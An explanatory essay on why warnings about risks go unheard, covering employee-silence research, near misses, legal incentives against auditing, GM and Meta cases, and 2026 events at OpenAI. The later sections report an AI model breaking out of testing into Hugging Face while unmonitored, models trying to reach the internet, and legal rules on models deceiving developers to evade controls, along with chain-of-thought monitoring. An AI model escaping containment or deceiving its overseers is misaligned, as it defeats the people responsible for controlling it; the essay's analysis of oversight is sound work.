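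Three years later, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85% recalled at least one time when they felt unable to raise an important issue with their boss. They had kept quiet about issues including colleagues' poor performance, problems with company processes, pay and ethical concerns. Many were afraid of looking like a troublemaker or damaging a relationship. They mentioned futility about as often as fear of outright punishment. The sample is small, and people may find it easier to tell an interviewer that they saw no point in speaking than that they were afraid. But the study suggests that much of the fear is about reputation, which a rule against dismissing people for their reports does little to protect.

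The surveys by Ethan Burris mentioned earlier ranked futility above fear as a reason for staying silent. The two may also affect behaviour differently. According to Psych Safety, which publishes guides to this research, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) challenged the usual assumption that silence is the absence of speaking up. They combined a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies, with a survey that followed employees for six months. How often people spoke up depended more on whether they thought it would have an effect, while how often they withheld something depended more on whether they felt safe. An employee might suggest improvements every week but never mention the one risk that would upset the boss. An AI company could therefore see the number of reports rise and still not hear about the most serious risks.

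### What is left of a warning at the top

A finding usually passes through several managers before it reaches anyone who can delay a launch, and each has the same reasons to soften it. Suppose a tester writes that an attacker can get past the model's safeguards in one attempt out of eight, and that the team has no fix. The team lead reports a weakness in the safeguards that needs further work. The department head mentions open issues in safeguard testing, and the executive in charge tells the launch meeting that testing is nearly complete. Nobody has lied, but the people at the meeting do not learn how often attacks succeed or that the team has no fix.

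The same thing can happen to a risk estimate. In the earlier example, the fix was worth its cost to the company as long as the chance of harm was above 2.15%. If four managers in turn cut the tester's 5% estimate by a fifth, because they think testers tend to exaggerate or because a lower figure is easier to defend, it falls to 4%, then 3.2%, then 2.6%, then about 2%. Given that figure, the executives correctly conclude that the fix isn't worth its cost.

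Estimates in real organisations can differ by far more than this. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In an appendix to its report, he noted that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers gave the lower ones. The softening of warnings as they passed up to managers may not fully explain the gap, since the managers also had a programme to defend.

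Passing a concern through another person doesn't always weaken it. Stubben, Burris and colleagues, in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, analysed over two million reports that employees of listed US companies made through internal reporting systems. Managers were more likely to believe and act on secondhand reports, in which employees described what they had heard from others, than on firsthand ones. These reports went into a formal system, so they did not go through several rounds of summary. They also covered all kinds of workplace concerns, whereas technical findings about a model may need the tester's own explanation. Even so, the result gives some hope to a tester who would prefer a colleague to submit the report.

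### How managers rate people who challenge a plan

Being less likeable matters more if the person who dislikes the news also writes the performance review. Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, compared employees who challenged existing policies with employees who supported them. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* describes the three studies:

| Setting | Participants | Result for people who challenged |
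|---|---|---|
| Survey of a restaurant business | 281 store managers and their supervisors | Worse performance ratings |
| Experiment with written scenarios | 45 business students and professionals, acting as managers | Worse ratings for performance and loyalty, seen as more threatening, ideas less likely to win acceptance |
| Team exercise on supplying a bookstore chain | 51 teams of four undergraduates | Worse performance ratings, less support for their suggestions |

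The restaurant survey shows that the pattern exists in a real workplace, but it can't show why, because people who do badly at their jobs may have more to complain about. The scenario experiment helps with this because participants judged an employee on paper and had no history with them. However, the experiment was small, and the judgements didn't affect anyone's career. The two methods have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion, which makes the finding more convincing than either would alone.

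A larger body of evidence separates suggestions for doing something better (promotive voice) from warnings about something harmful (prohibitive voice). *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine, 2017) found that employees who made more suggestions tended to have better job performance, while those who raised more concerns tended to have worse performance. When the analysis combined the two kinds, speaking up had a moderate positive link with job performance, but the link disappeared after accounting for how well people did their core tasks and how much they helped out beyond them. These are correlations, and in such studies the manager who heard the concern is often the one who rated the employee's performance.

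A safety finding is almost always bad news. A tester might get a better reception by also proposing a fix, which at least gives the sponsor something to agree to. But a fix that delays the launch still challenges the sponsor's plan, and testers who feel they must offer a solution may keep quiet about flaws they can't fix.

Managers can also penalise people in ways that performance ratings don't record. NC State University's *Why Do Leaders Like Bootlickers* (2025) describes a field study and an experiment in which leaders found challenges threatening and gave less autonomy to the employees who made them. Leaders took support as a sign that an employee shared their goals. Employees who challenged something seemed less threatening if they also helped the leader personally. At an AI company, a sponsor who reacted like this might stop inviting a tester to planning meetings and sincerely believe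 the reason was that the tester was a poor fit.

A good relationship with the boss offers less protection than employees might hope. The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships* describes a study which found that employees who felt close to their leaders did not raise more concerns, and that leaders were not more receptive to them. The researchers had expected both.

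Results from restaurants may apply only partly to AI companies. Most of this research defines voice as something employees choose to do beyond their duties, but a safety evaluator's duty is to report flaws. Sponsors will probably forgive a test result more easily than an unsolicited objection. That protection probably ends when the evaluator also says that the launch should wait, because this challenges the plan in Burris's sense. AI testers are also harder to replace than restaurant staff, though much more money depends on the launches they threaten.

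### Colleagues and the finder's own energy

*Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025) reviews 163 articles on what happens after employees speak up, including how their colleagues respond. Some colleagues ostracise them. In one study, people who had been ostracised came to think that their own ideas were poor, and thought less of other people's contributions too. Even employees whose managers backed their ideas sometimes felt that colleagues envied them.

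Raising concerns is also tiring. Nieberle and Fladerer report that people felt some relief right after voicing a concern in a meeting, but that people felt worse by the end of days when they had raised concerns. Making suggestions left people less depleted, while raising concerns left them more depleted and less likely to speak up again. Encouragement from a manager reduced their anxiety. There is less evidence on concerns than on suggestions, and some of it conflicts.

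According to the review, managers sometimes respond to a good point by asking the person who made it to carry out the change. The extra work overloaded employees, and they regretted having spoken up. An AI company that by default makes the person who finds a safety risk responsible for fixing it is therefore likely to raise *c*, even if it means the assignment as a compliment.

### When nothing goes wrong

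A tester who correctly warns of a rare harm will usually look wrong afterwards. If a flaw has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and the company launches anyway, there will be no disaster 95% of the time. A tester who gives five such warnings, all of them accurate, has a 77% chance of seeing none come true. Performance reviews happen every year or half-year, long before anyone could tell this tester from one who worries too much.

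A harmless launch is very weak evidence against the warning. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 50% chance that the 5% risk is real, and that otherwise there is no risk. After one harmless launch, the executive should still think there is a 49% chance that the risk is real, and after ten, a 37% chance. But people tend to treat a good outcome as much stronger evidence than this.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants to judge a manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped some checks under time pressure. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, but the outcomes differed. In the first, the mission succeeded. In the second, a near miss, a flaw caused a problem after launch and the mission survived only through luck. In the third, the same flaw destroyed it. Participants judged the lucky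 manager about as favourably as the successful one, and much more favourably than the one whose mission failed. The ratings were about the manager, but anyone who had asked for the checks would presumably have looked overcautious in the first two versions and wise in the third.

Near misses can also make people bolder. In another of their experiments, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on through bad weather. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, although the odds of damage were the same. Similarly, after foam insulation came off the space shuttle's fuel tank on many flights without causing a disaster, NASA engineers and managers came to treat the foam loss as a maintenance issue. In 2003, a piece of foam fatally damaged *Columbia*.

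This is a serious mistake, because a near miss is usually strong evidence that the warning was right. Suppose near misses happen in one launch out of five if the flaw is real, and in one out of a hundred if it isn't. An executive who thought there was a 50% chance that the flaw was real should raise that estimate to about 95% after a near miss.

How people describe a near miss affects what they learn from it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more precautions against hurricanes when the story of an earlier escape emphasised how close the damage had come, and fewer when the story was just that nothing had happened. An AI company has the same choice of description whenever a model under test tries to reach the internet and a firewall happens to stop it. The sponsor can truthfully report that the defences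 held, while the tester can also truthfully report that the model tried to get out and only one barrier stopped it.

The experiments used short written cases and simple simulations, but some participants in Dillon and Tinsley's research worked at NASA or for its contractors, so the effect is not confined to students. AI companies are probably quite exposed to it because they release models often, and each release without a catastrophe makes earlier objections look a little less justified.

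### When reporting helps

Some research finds that speaking up helps people's careers. Burris et al. (2022) describe one line of studies that links it to higher performance ratings, and another in which researchers expect managers to retaliate against it. Both can be right, since managers may reward ideas that help them and punish those that threaten them. Nieberle and Fladerer also cite studies in which employees who spoke up felt they had higher status and felt more appreciated by managers and colleagues.

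Being respected by colleagues can lead to promotion. *The Social Consequences of Voice* (McClean et al., 2018) found that men who offered their teams ideas gained status and became more likely to emerge as leaders, but women who did the same gained much less. That result concerns suggestions, so it is weak evidence of what happens to a tester who raises a serious concern.

Amy Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared medication errors across eight hospital units and expected the best-led teams to make the fewest. Instead, units with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded error rates. Edmondson suspected that they were reporting more errors, not making more. A second researcher, who did not know the error figures, visited the units and found large differences in how openly staff discussed mistakes. The units where staff were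 more open were also the ones with higher recorded error rates.

Edmondson later developed this into the idea of psychological safety, the shared belief that a team will not embarrass or punish someone for admitting a mistake, asking a question or raising a concern. The study covered only eight units and could not count unrecorded errors, so it can't prove that the open teams were safer. But it is a good reason not to rank teams by how many problems they report. An AI company that treated many findings as a sign of bad engineering would reward teams whose members kept quiet.

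The nurses were mostly reporting errors from their own unit's work, and their manager could often act on a report without asking for money. A safety tester is more likely to report a flaw in another team's product, to people who will have to pay for the fix. Psychological safety within the testing team makes the flaw easier to discuss there, but it doesn't give the sponsor any reason to welcome the report.

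*My manager endorsed my coworkers voice* reports an experiment and a workplace study of employees who saw their manager back a colleague's idea. They became more confident that speaking up would get results, and spoke up more themselves. Some also found the colleague's success threatening and responded with avoidant, counterproductive behaviour. So a sponsor who visibly delays a launch because of a finding probably raises *q* for every tester who hears about it, although the tester who made the finding may face some envy.

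## How legal exposure discourages organisations from looking for risks

The company's lawyers may side with a sponsor who dislikes a finding, because a written finding can hurt the company in court. Suppose the tester in the earlier example describes the flaw in a memo, the company launches anyway, the disaster happens and injured customers sue. In the United States, each side in a lawsuit can make the other hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery, so the customers' lawyers will probably get the memo.

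### What changes once a risk is in writing

With the memo, those lawyers can show that the company knew about the flaw, instead of having to argue that it should have known. A court may then award punitive damages, which punish a defendant for consciously ignoring a danger, on top of ordinary compensation. Knowledge can also trigger a reporting deadline. According to the *Consent Order* (2014) between General Motors and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, a carmaker has five working days to notify the agency after determining that a defect affects safety.

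In the tester's example, launching without a fix had an expected loss of $100 million. If the memo would expose the company to another $1 billion in punitive damages, a 5% chance of disaster raises the expected loss to $150 million. That strengthens the case for the $43 million fix. But if the sponsor will get the launch through without the fix anyway, the memo only adds $50 million to the company's expected loss. A lawyer who expects that outcome would rather the tester wrote nothing down, or never ran the test.

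Companies can keep some of what they write out of court through legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege covers what employees tell the company's lawyers but not the underlying facts, so copying a lawyer into an email does not make a test result secret. Courts also refuse to protect communications that further a crime or fraud. A company can lose privilege by circulating a document widely, so the engineers who could fix a flaw may never read the analysis of it.

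Ignorance also gives limited protection. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat defendants who deliberately avoided the truth as if they had known it. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, that the defendant must believe a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who cancels a test because a colleague has warned that the product will fail it might meet both conditions, while a company that tests too little without such a warning probably meets neither.

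A company that doesn't look for a risk can still be negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a US court faulted a tugboat's owners for not carrying a working radio receiver. Most tugboats didn't carry one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a court could decide that a software company should have run a cheap test that would have exposed a serious flaw, even if its competitors didn't. Ignorance of the flaw is therefore only a partial defence, since the company may still owe compensation for the harm but is less likely to owe punitive damages.

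### Why a firm may avoid an audit

During an expensive environmental review, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that beer spilled at its brewery in Golden, Colorado, was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the emissions, which the state would never have known about otherwise, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) use the case in *Environmental Self-Auditing* to introduce a model of why firms investigate themselves too little.

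In the model, a firm doesn't know how much harm it is causing and can't fix anything until it does an audit. But the audit creates documents and informs employees, which makes the regulator more likely to detect any problem the firm leaves unfixed.

In this invented example, a firm's factory has a 50% chance of having a leak that does $10 million of harm. An audit costs $1 million and always finds any leak, and a repair costs $6 million. The regulator detects an unrepaired leak 30% of the time if the firm has done an audit and 15% if it hasn't. The regulator wants a firm that knows about a leak to take the full harm into account, so it sets the fine at $33.3 million, which makes the expected fine $10 million at a 30% chance of detection.

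| Average cost | Audit, and repair any leak | No audit |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | $1 million | 0 |
| Repair | $3 million | 0 |
| Fine | 0 | $2.5 million |
| **Total for the firm** | **$4 million** | **$2.5 million** |
| Harm to other people | 0 | $5 million |
| **Total for society, leaving out the fine** | **$4 million** | **$5 million** |

The audit would save society $1 million, but the firm is $1.5 million better off without it. The firm would repair a leak it knew about, because the repair costs $6 million and the expected fine for ignoring a known leak is $10 million. It skips the audit because the expected fine for a leak it doesn't know about is only $5 million.

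An audit can also reveal problems that do less harm than they would cost to fix. The firm leaves these alone, and is then more likely to be fined for them than if it had never looked. Industry complains mostly about these extra fines, but Pfaff and Sanchirico show that firms would audit too little even without them, because a firm that doesn't look faces too low a fine for problems worth fixing.

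Simply doubling the fine would make the audit worthwhile, but it could also lead a firm to make repairs that cost more than the harm they prevent. A firm that found a leak would face an expected fine of $20 million for $10 million of harm, so it would pay for a repair that cost $15 million.

### How to make looking worthwhile

A firm has no legal reason to avoid an audit if its expected fine for a given harm is the same whether or not it audits. In the example, the regulator could fine firms $33.3 million if they had done an audit and $66.7 million if they hadn't. The expected fine for an unrepaired leak would then be $10 million in both cases. Auditing would still cost the firm $4 million on average, but not auditing would now cost it $5 million, so it would audit. The firm would qualify for the lower fine by auditing, even if it then left the leak unrepaired, but that fine is still high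 enough to make it repair the leak.

Regulators usually can't see how hard a firm has looked. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest three things they could go by instead:

- **How the regulator found the problem.** Audits leave a paper trail, so an incriminating document suggests that the firm investigated. Suppose that such documents lead to 70% of detections at firms that did an audit and 20% at firms that didn't. With the detection rates above, the regulator could charge one and a third times the harm when a document gave the firm away, and eight times the harm otherwise. (The paper prints the lower figure as one third, but the sums balance only at one and a third.)
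- **Whether the firm disclosed the problem.** The regulator charges a fine equal to the harm if the firm reports it, and a much larger one if the regulator has to find it. This works only if firms can't report their minor problems and hide the serious ones.
- **Whether the firm would have wanted to fix it.** The regulator adds a penalty for any problem that the firm would have fixed if it had known. Pfaff and Sanchirico call this "inverse negligence". It punishes ignorance, whereas criminal law tends to punish knowledge.

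US courts often do the opposite of the first suggestion, since an incriminating memo can lead to punitive damages.

### The Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lower penalties since 1995 for violations that firms discover themselves. One part of its fines reflects the gravity of the violation, and the other recovers whatever the firm gained by breaking the rules. According to EPA, a firm that meets all nine conditions of the policy pays none of the gravity part. The conditions include finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance system, disclosing it within 21 days, correcting it, usually within 60 days, and preventing it from happening again. A firm that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets a 75% reduction in the gravity part.

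The 21 days begin when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. That employee can be a junior technician, and the period can begin before any manager has heard of the problem, so companies have a good reason to make sure bad news reaches managers quickly.

The policy differs from Pfaff and Sanchirico's proposals in ways that matter for dangerous problems. A firm must disclose and correct a violation to get the discount, so an audit is still a legal risk for a firm that can't afford the repair. The policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm or may have presented an imminent and substantial danger, and those found through monitoring the law already required.

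In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations that firms disclosed under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with those in EPA's ordinary enforcement cases. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17% of the ordinary ones. The average fine before any discount was $5,674 per disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases.

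The structure of the discount may explain part of this gap. Disclosure pays when the chance that EPA would find the violation anyway is greater than the share of the fine that the company would still owe after disclosing. The telephone company GTE disclosed that it had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. EPA collected the $52,264 that GTE had gained by this and waived the other $2.38 million, or 98% of the fine. Disclosure was therefore worthwhile if GTE thought it had more than about a 2% chance of getting caught. For a factory whose savings from not installing pollution controls make up half of its fine, disclosure pays only if the chance of detection is above 50%.

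Pfaff and Sanchirico consider other explanations. Firms might disclose trivial violations to distract EPA from serious ones, or paperwork failures might be cheaper to find. Disclosing an illegal emission can also help private plaintiffs, who are not bound by EPA's discount. Nobody knows how many firms found serious violations and fixed them without disclosing them, which might count as a success. Disclosures of minor violations still seem to have been common much later. Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018) reported about 545 disclosures a year through EPA's online system, over half under the emergency planning law that accounted for most of the earlier paperwork cases.

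Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. In an earlier version of the study, however, they found strong evidence of improvement only at facilities with clean past records, so the policy may work best for the firms that regulators worry about least.

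Some states made audit documents privileged, while others gave firms immunity from penalties for violations they reported. Guerrero and Innes (2013), in *Self-Policing Statutes*, studied state industries from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege tended to reduce toxic pollution by encouraging audits. Sweeping immunity increased pollution because firms had less reason to prevent violations. This fits the model, in which a firm needs protection from the extra penalties that come from looking for violations but should still pay for the harm it does.

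Lawyers advise firms to use both privilege and the discount. D'Angelo and Green (2025), in *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration*, suggest having lawyers manage an audit to keep its findings confidential, and being "strategic" about which problems to disclose and which just to correct. This is ordinary advice from a law firm, and correcting a problem privately still solves it, but the regulator cannot check repairs it does not know about.

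### General Motors and the words to avoid

In February 2014, General Motors (GM) began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, cutting power and sometimes preventing the airbags from inflating. The recall grew to about 2.2 million vehicles in the United States. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) reports 124 deaths and 275 injuries linked to the switches.

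GM knew about the danger for years before reporting it. In *GM Consent Order Press Conference*, NHTSA's acting head, Friedman (2014), said that a supplier had told GM as early as 2009 that the airbags would not work unless the key was in the run position. In September 2012, a GM engineer explained in an email that a driver's knee could turn the ignition off and so disable the airbags. A committee recommended a recall only in December 2013, and executives then took until the end of January to agree to report the defect. GM admitted that it had reported too late and paid the maximum penalty of $35 million.

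NHTSA also objected to how GM had taught its staff to write. A 2008 training presentation listed 69 words and phrases to avoid, by the count in The Hill's *GM to staff*. Some were lurid, such as "deathtrap" and "rolling sarcophagus", but the list also included "defect", "dangerous", "safety" and "problem". GM suggested replacing "problem" with "issue, condition, matter", and "defective" with "does not perform to design". It also asked staff to imagine seeing their words in a major newspaper.

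Some of this was good advice. An engineer learns more from reading that a part has a visible crack 25 mm long than from reading that it is bad, and the slides also told staff to make sure they dealt with the risks they identified. But the examples of unhelpful comments from drivers of company cars included "Dangerous... almost caused accident". Leaving that out would have removed the main reason to read the comment quickly. The legal duty to notify NHTSA also depends on the company deciding that a defect is related to safety, and GM was training engineers not to use the words they would naturally have used to raise that question.

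Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, concluded that the training had contributed to the lack of urgency, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*. Some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any, according to his report, quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. The employees may have misjudged what the lawyers wanted.

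Fear of liability doesn't explain everything that went wrong. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that GM's lawyers failed to heed warnings that the company could face punitive damages, so legal exposure did not prompt a fix when it should have. The switch also passed through many committees, but nobody was clearly responsible for the decision. Valukas found incompetence and neglect but no deliberate concealment. *Documents show GM knew of ignition-switch issue* (ABA Journal) reports that lawyers for one victim's family disputed this, saying internal documents showed that GM knew of the safety issue and chose to ignore it. Valukas also chaired a law firm that already worked for GM, which is a reason to treat his more favourable conclusion with some caution.

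Under the settlement, GM had to disavow the advice that had weakened safety messages. It also agreed not to delay meetings about possible recalls while it looked for the precise cause of a defect or a way to fix it. Engineers could therefore get a decision on whether a car was dangerous before anyone knew how to repair it.

### Meta's research on young users

Meta had more to fear from its own research after 2021, when former employee Frances Haugen leaked its internal studies of Instagram's effects on teenagers. In September 2025, the Washington Post reported that current and former employees had given Congress documents about later research on children's safety in virtual reality. They alleged that after the leak, Meta's lawyers had begun to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive studies. The documents described advice to involve lawyers so that legal privilege would cover the work,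 and to avoid terms such as "illegal" and "not compliant".

Meta said the allegations used a few examples to build a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can approve many studies while steering them away from the questions whose answers would be most damaging in court.

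Attorney-client privilege does not always keep legal advice about research confidential. In October 2025, a District of Columbia Superior Court judge ruled that Meta could not use it to withhold certain communications in which lawyers had advised on research into harm to teenagers, because the crime-fraud exception applied. Meta disagreed, saying that these were routine legal discussions and that it had not deleted any research.

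In March 2026, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. A Los Angeles jury then found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about a young woman's use of social media, and awarded compensation and punitive damages. Meta said it would appeal. Internal documents were important evidence in both trials. Another company could conclude that it should act on its research sooner, or that it should do less research.

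### What this means for AI companies

An AI company has less freedom to stay ignorant than the factory in Pfaff and Sanchirico's model. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail, and to report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and protects some employees who report dangers. If a developer promises in its framework to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, it would take a legal risk by skipping the test.

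But these rules focus mainly on catastrophic risks, so developers still decide how closely to study many others, such as whether a chatbot makes lonely users more dependent on it. The legal reasons for not looking are likely to be strongest for these other risks, because a product with hundreds of millions of users can attract many lawsuits. Meta's experience also involved everyday harm to users.

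The wording of a legal duty or safety framework affects how much a company gains from leaving a question open. A carmaker's deadline starts once it has determined that a defect affects safety, so it can gain time by not deciding. OpenAI, by contrast, slowed its work on Astra after concluding that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Under a rule that makes such doubt a reason to act, a company that wants to proceed has to do more testing.

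Rules can also avoid penalising the search for risks. California's law requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that shows an increased risk of catastrophe, but it exempts deception that occurs in a test designed to bring it out. A red team can therefore provoke such deception without having to report it under this rule.

Heavier penalties for hiding known dangers could encourage disclosure but discourage testing. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models a manager who privately learns bad news and risks a lawsuit by concealing it. The threat of litigation makes the manager disclose some bad news early, though not all of it. One of the paper's examples is the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed to pay $3 billion after four employees told the government that it had concealed two internal studies of a diabetes drug.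 But the manager in the model receives information without looking for it, whereas an AI company has to pay for its tests. A bigger penalty for concealment makes a bad result more expensive, which could discourage testing unless there is also a penalty for not testing.

Companies have to judge whether writing findings down protects them or exposes them. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible AI developers, because it shows that they took care, and US courts can treat even voluntary safety standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that good records of governance can significantly reduce liability. That evidence comes from another industry, and the argument only holds for companies that fix the risks they find, because a record of a risk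 that a company found and ignored helps the people suing it.

So a company saves money by documenting flaws only if it fixes enough of them. In the example at the start of this section, a memo about a flaw that the company did not fix cost it $50 million on average. Suppose a record of a flaw it did fix would save it $10 million on average, because the record would be evidence of care if something else went wrong later. Writing down its findings would then save the company money only if it fixed more than five out of every six. A lawyer who tells testers to write less may therefore be giving sound legal advice when the company has no money for fixes. Setting aside that money gives the lawyer a reason to want good records.

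In *On closed-door AI safety research*, a former OpenAI policy researcher describes it as much harder at AI companies to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. The researcher openly speculates about the reasons, and worries about reputation could explain the difficulty as well as legal fears could. The essay is also about publication, so it doesn't show how freely staff write about unsolved problems inside the company.

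## What has happened to people who raised risks at AI companies

Months before an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing could not slow down without putting release dates at risk. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter to OpenAI from 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives, who cite the New York Times.

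The two employees had a specific finding and took it to people who could act on it. They were right about the gap, since OpenAI later admitted that it had not been monitoring the model involved. When OpenAI later ran its new monitors on a replay of the incident, they flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers built those monitors knowing what had happened, so monitors built before the incident might well have done worse.

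That warning failed because of a launch schedule, whether or not anyone punished the people who gave it. The dispute that followed at OpenAI in the autumn was about punishment.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked on whether people can monitor what AI models are doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. At OpenAI, Korbak had investigated why such monitoring had become harder with Astra-class models. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep it from becoming harder still. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

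Korbak and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to audit the incident. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, so his job required him to discuss an embarrassing failure with outsiders.

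In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied acting outside the mandates of their jobs. They also denied leaking a story to The Information, a technology news site, about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They wrote that they had no reason to leak it, because the leak had undermined their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs.

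Each of them also gave a personal account:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, in a meeting and not in writing, that it was firing him because of the way he communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while he was working on it.
- **Wang** said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident she told the executive within minutes.
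- **Balesni** said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, had checked in with his managers and had understood that senior people supported the work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) relays an internal memo in which a research leader praised the researchers' safety work and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." A spokesperson described a "pattern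 of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI did not directly answer when a reporter asked which policies the researchers had broken.

More details came out later in October. Constantin writes that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the researchers were suspected of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

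The House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked it to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, but companies do not have to answer letters from individual members of Congress.

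### What the public evidence can settle

Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the three researchers and that dealing with outsiders was part of at least Korbak's and Balesni's work. They disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule and whether that was the real reason they were fired. As of 11 October, Bot Mutiny knew of no outside review that had tested either account.

Some of the evidence supports the researchers' suspicions. In September, all three had posted about safety concerns or in favour of slowing frontier development, and they lost their jobs within weeks. OpenAI has not named the rules they broke, and Korbak says he received no written reason. But companies often have legal reasons to say little about former employees, and OpenAI would be unlikely to publish model designs it suspected someone of leaking.

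Other evidence supports OpenAI. According to the researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The company didn't dismiss everyone who wanted to slow down, so holding that view can't by itself explain the firings. OpenAI had also invited METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

The disappearing messages are weak evidence of leaking, because people who just value their privacy use them too. Suppose 90% of leakers in this field use disappearing messages, and so do 60% of people who have never leaked. An investigator who thought there was a 20% chance that someone was a leaker should raise that estimate to only about 27% after learning that the person uses them. The messages might also have cleared the researchers if they had still existed.

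Part of the dispute may be over wording. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled "sensitive" information, while the researchers deny sharing anything "confidential". A summary of a safety problem with the technical details removed might be sensitive without being confidential. Comparing what the researchers shared with the text of OpenAI's rules at the time would settle much of the disagreement.

Even proof that the researchers broke a rule would not settle why OpenAI fired them, because an employer can punish a real violation that it would have overlooked in someone less troublesome. The most useful evidence would therefore be how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material with outsiders. The researchers' suspicions would look much stronger if those employees kept their jobs, while OpenAI's account would look much stronger if it had fired people for the same conduct who had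 never raised a safety concern.

### The effect on those who remain

Korbak et al. wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work as they had before. They cannot easily prove this from outside the company, but we would expect it from the reporting rule, because a researcher who hears about the dismissals will raise their estimate of *c*, what they would personally lose by reporting, even if OpenAI was entirely in the right.

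Suppose a researcher would lose $1.5 million if dismissed, the average value of a year's stock-based pay at OpenAI. If the researcher used to think that working closely with an outside evaluator carried a 0.1% risk of dismissal, the expected loss was $1,500. If the firings raise that estimate to 2%, the expected loss becomes $30,000. Many people would sense this increase even though few would calculate it.

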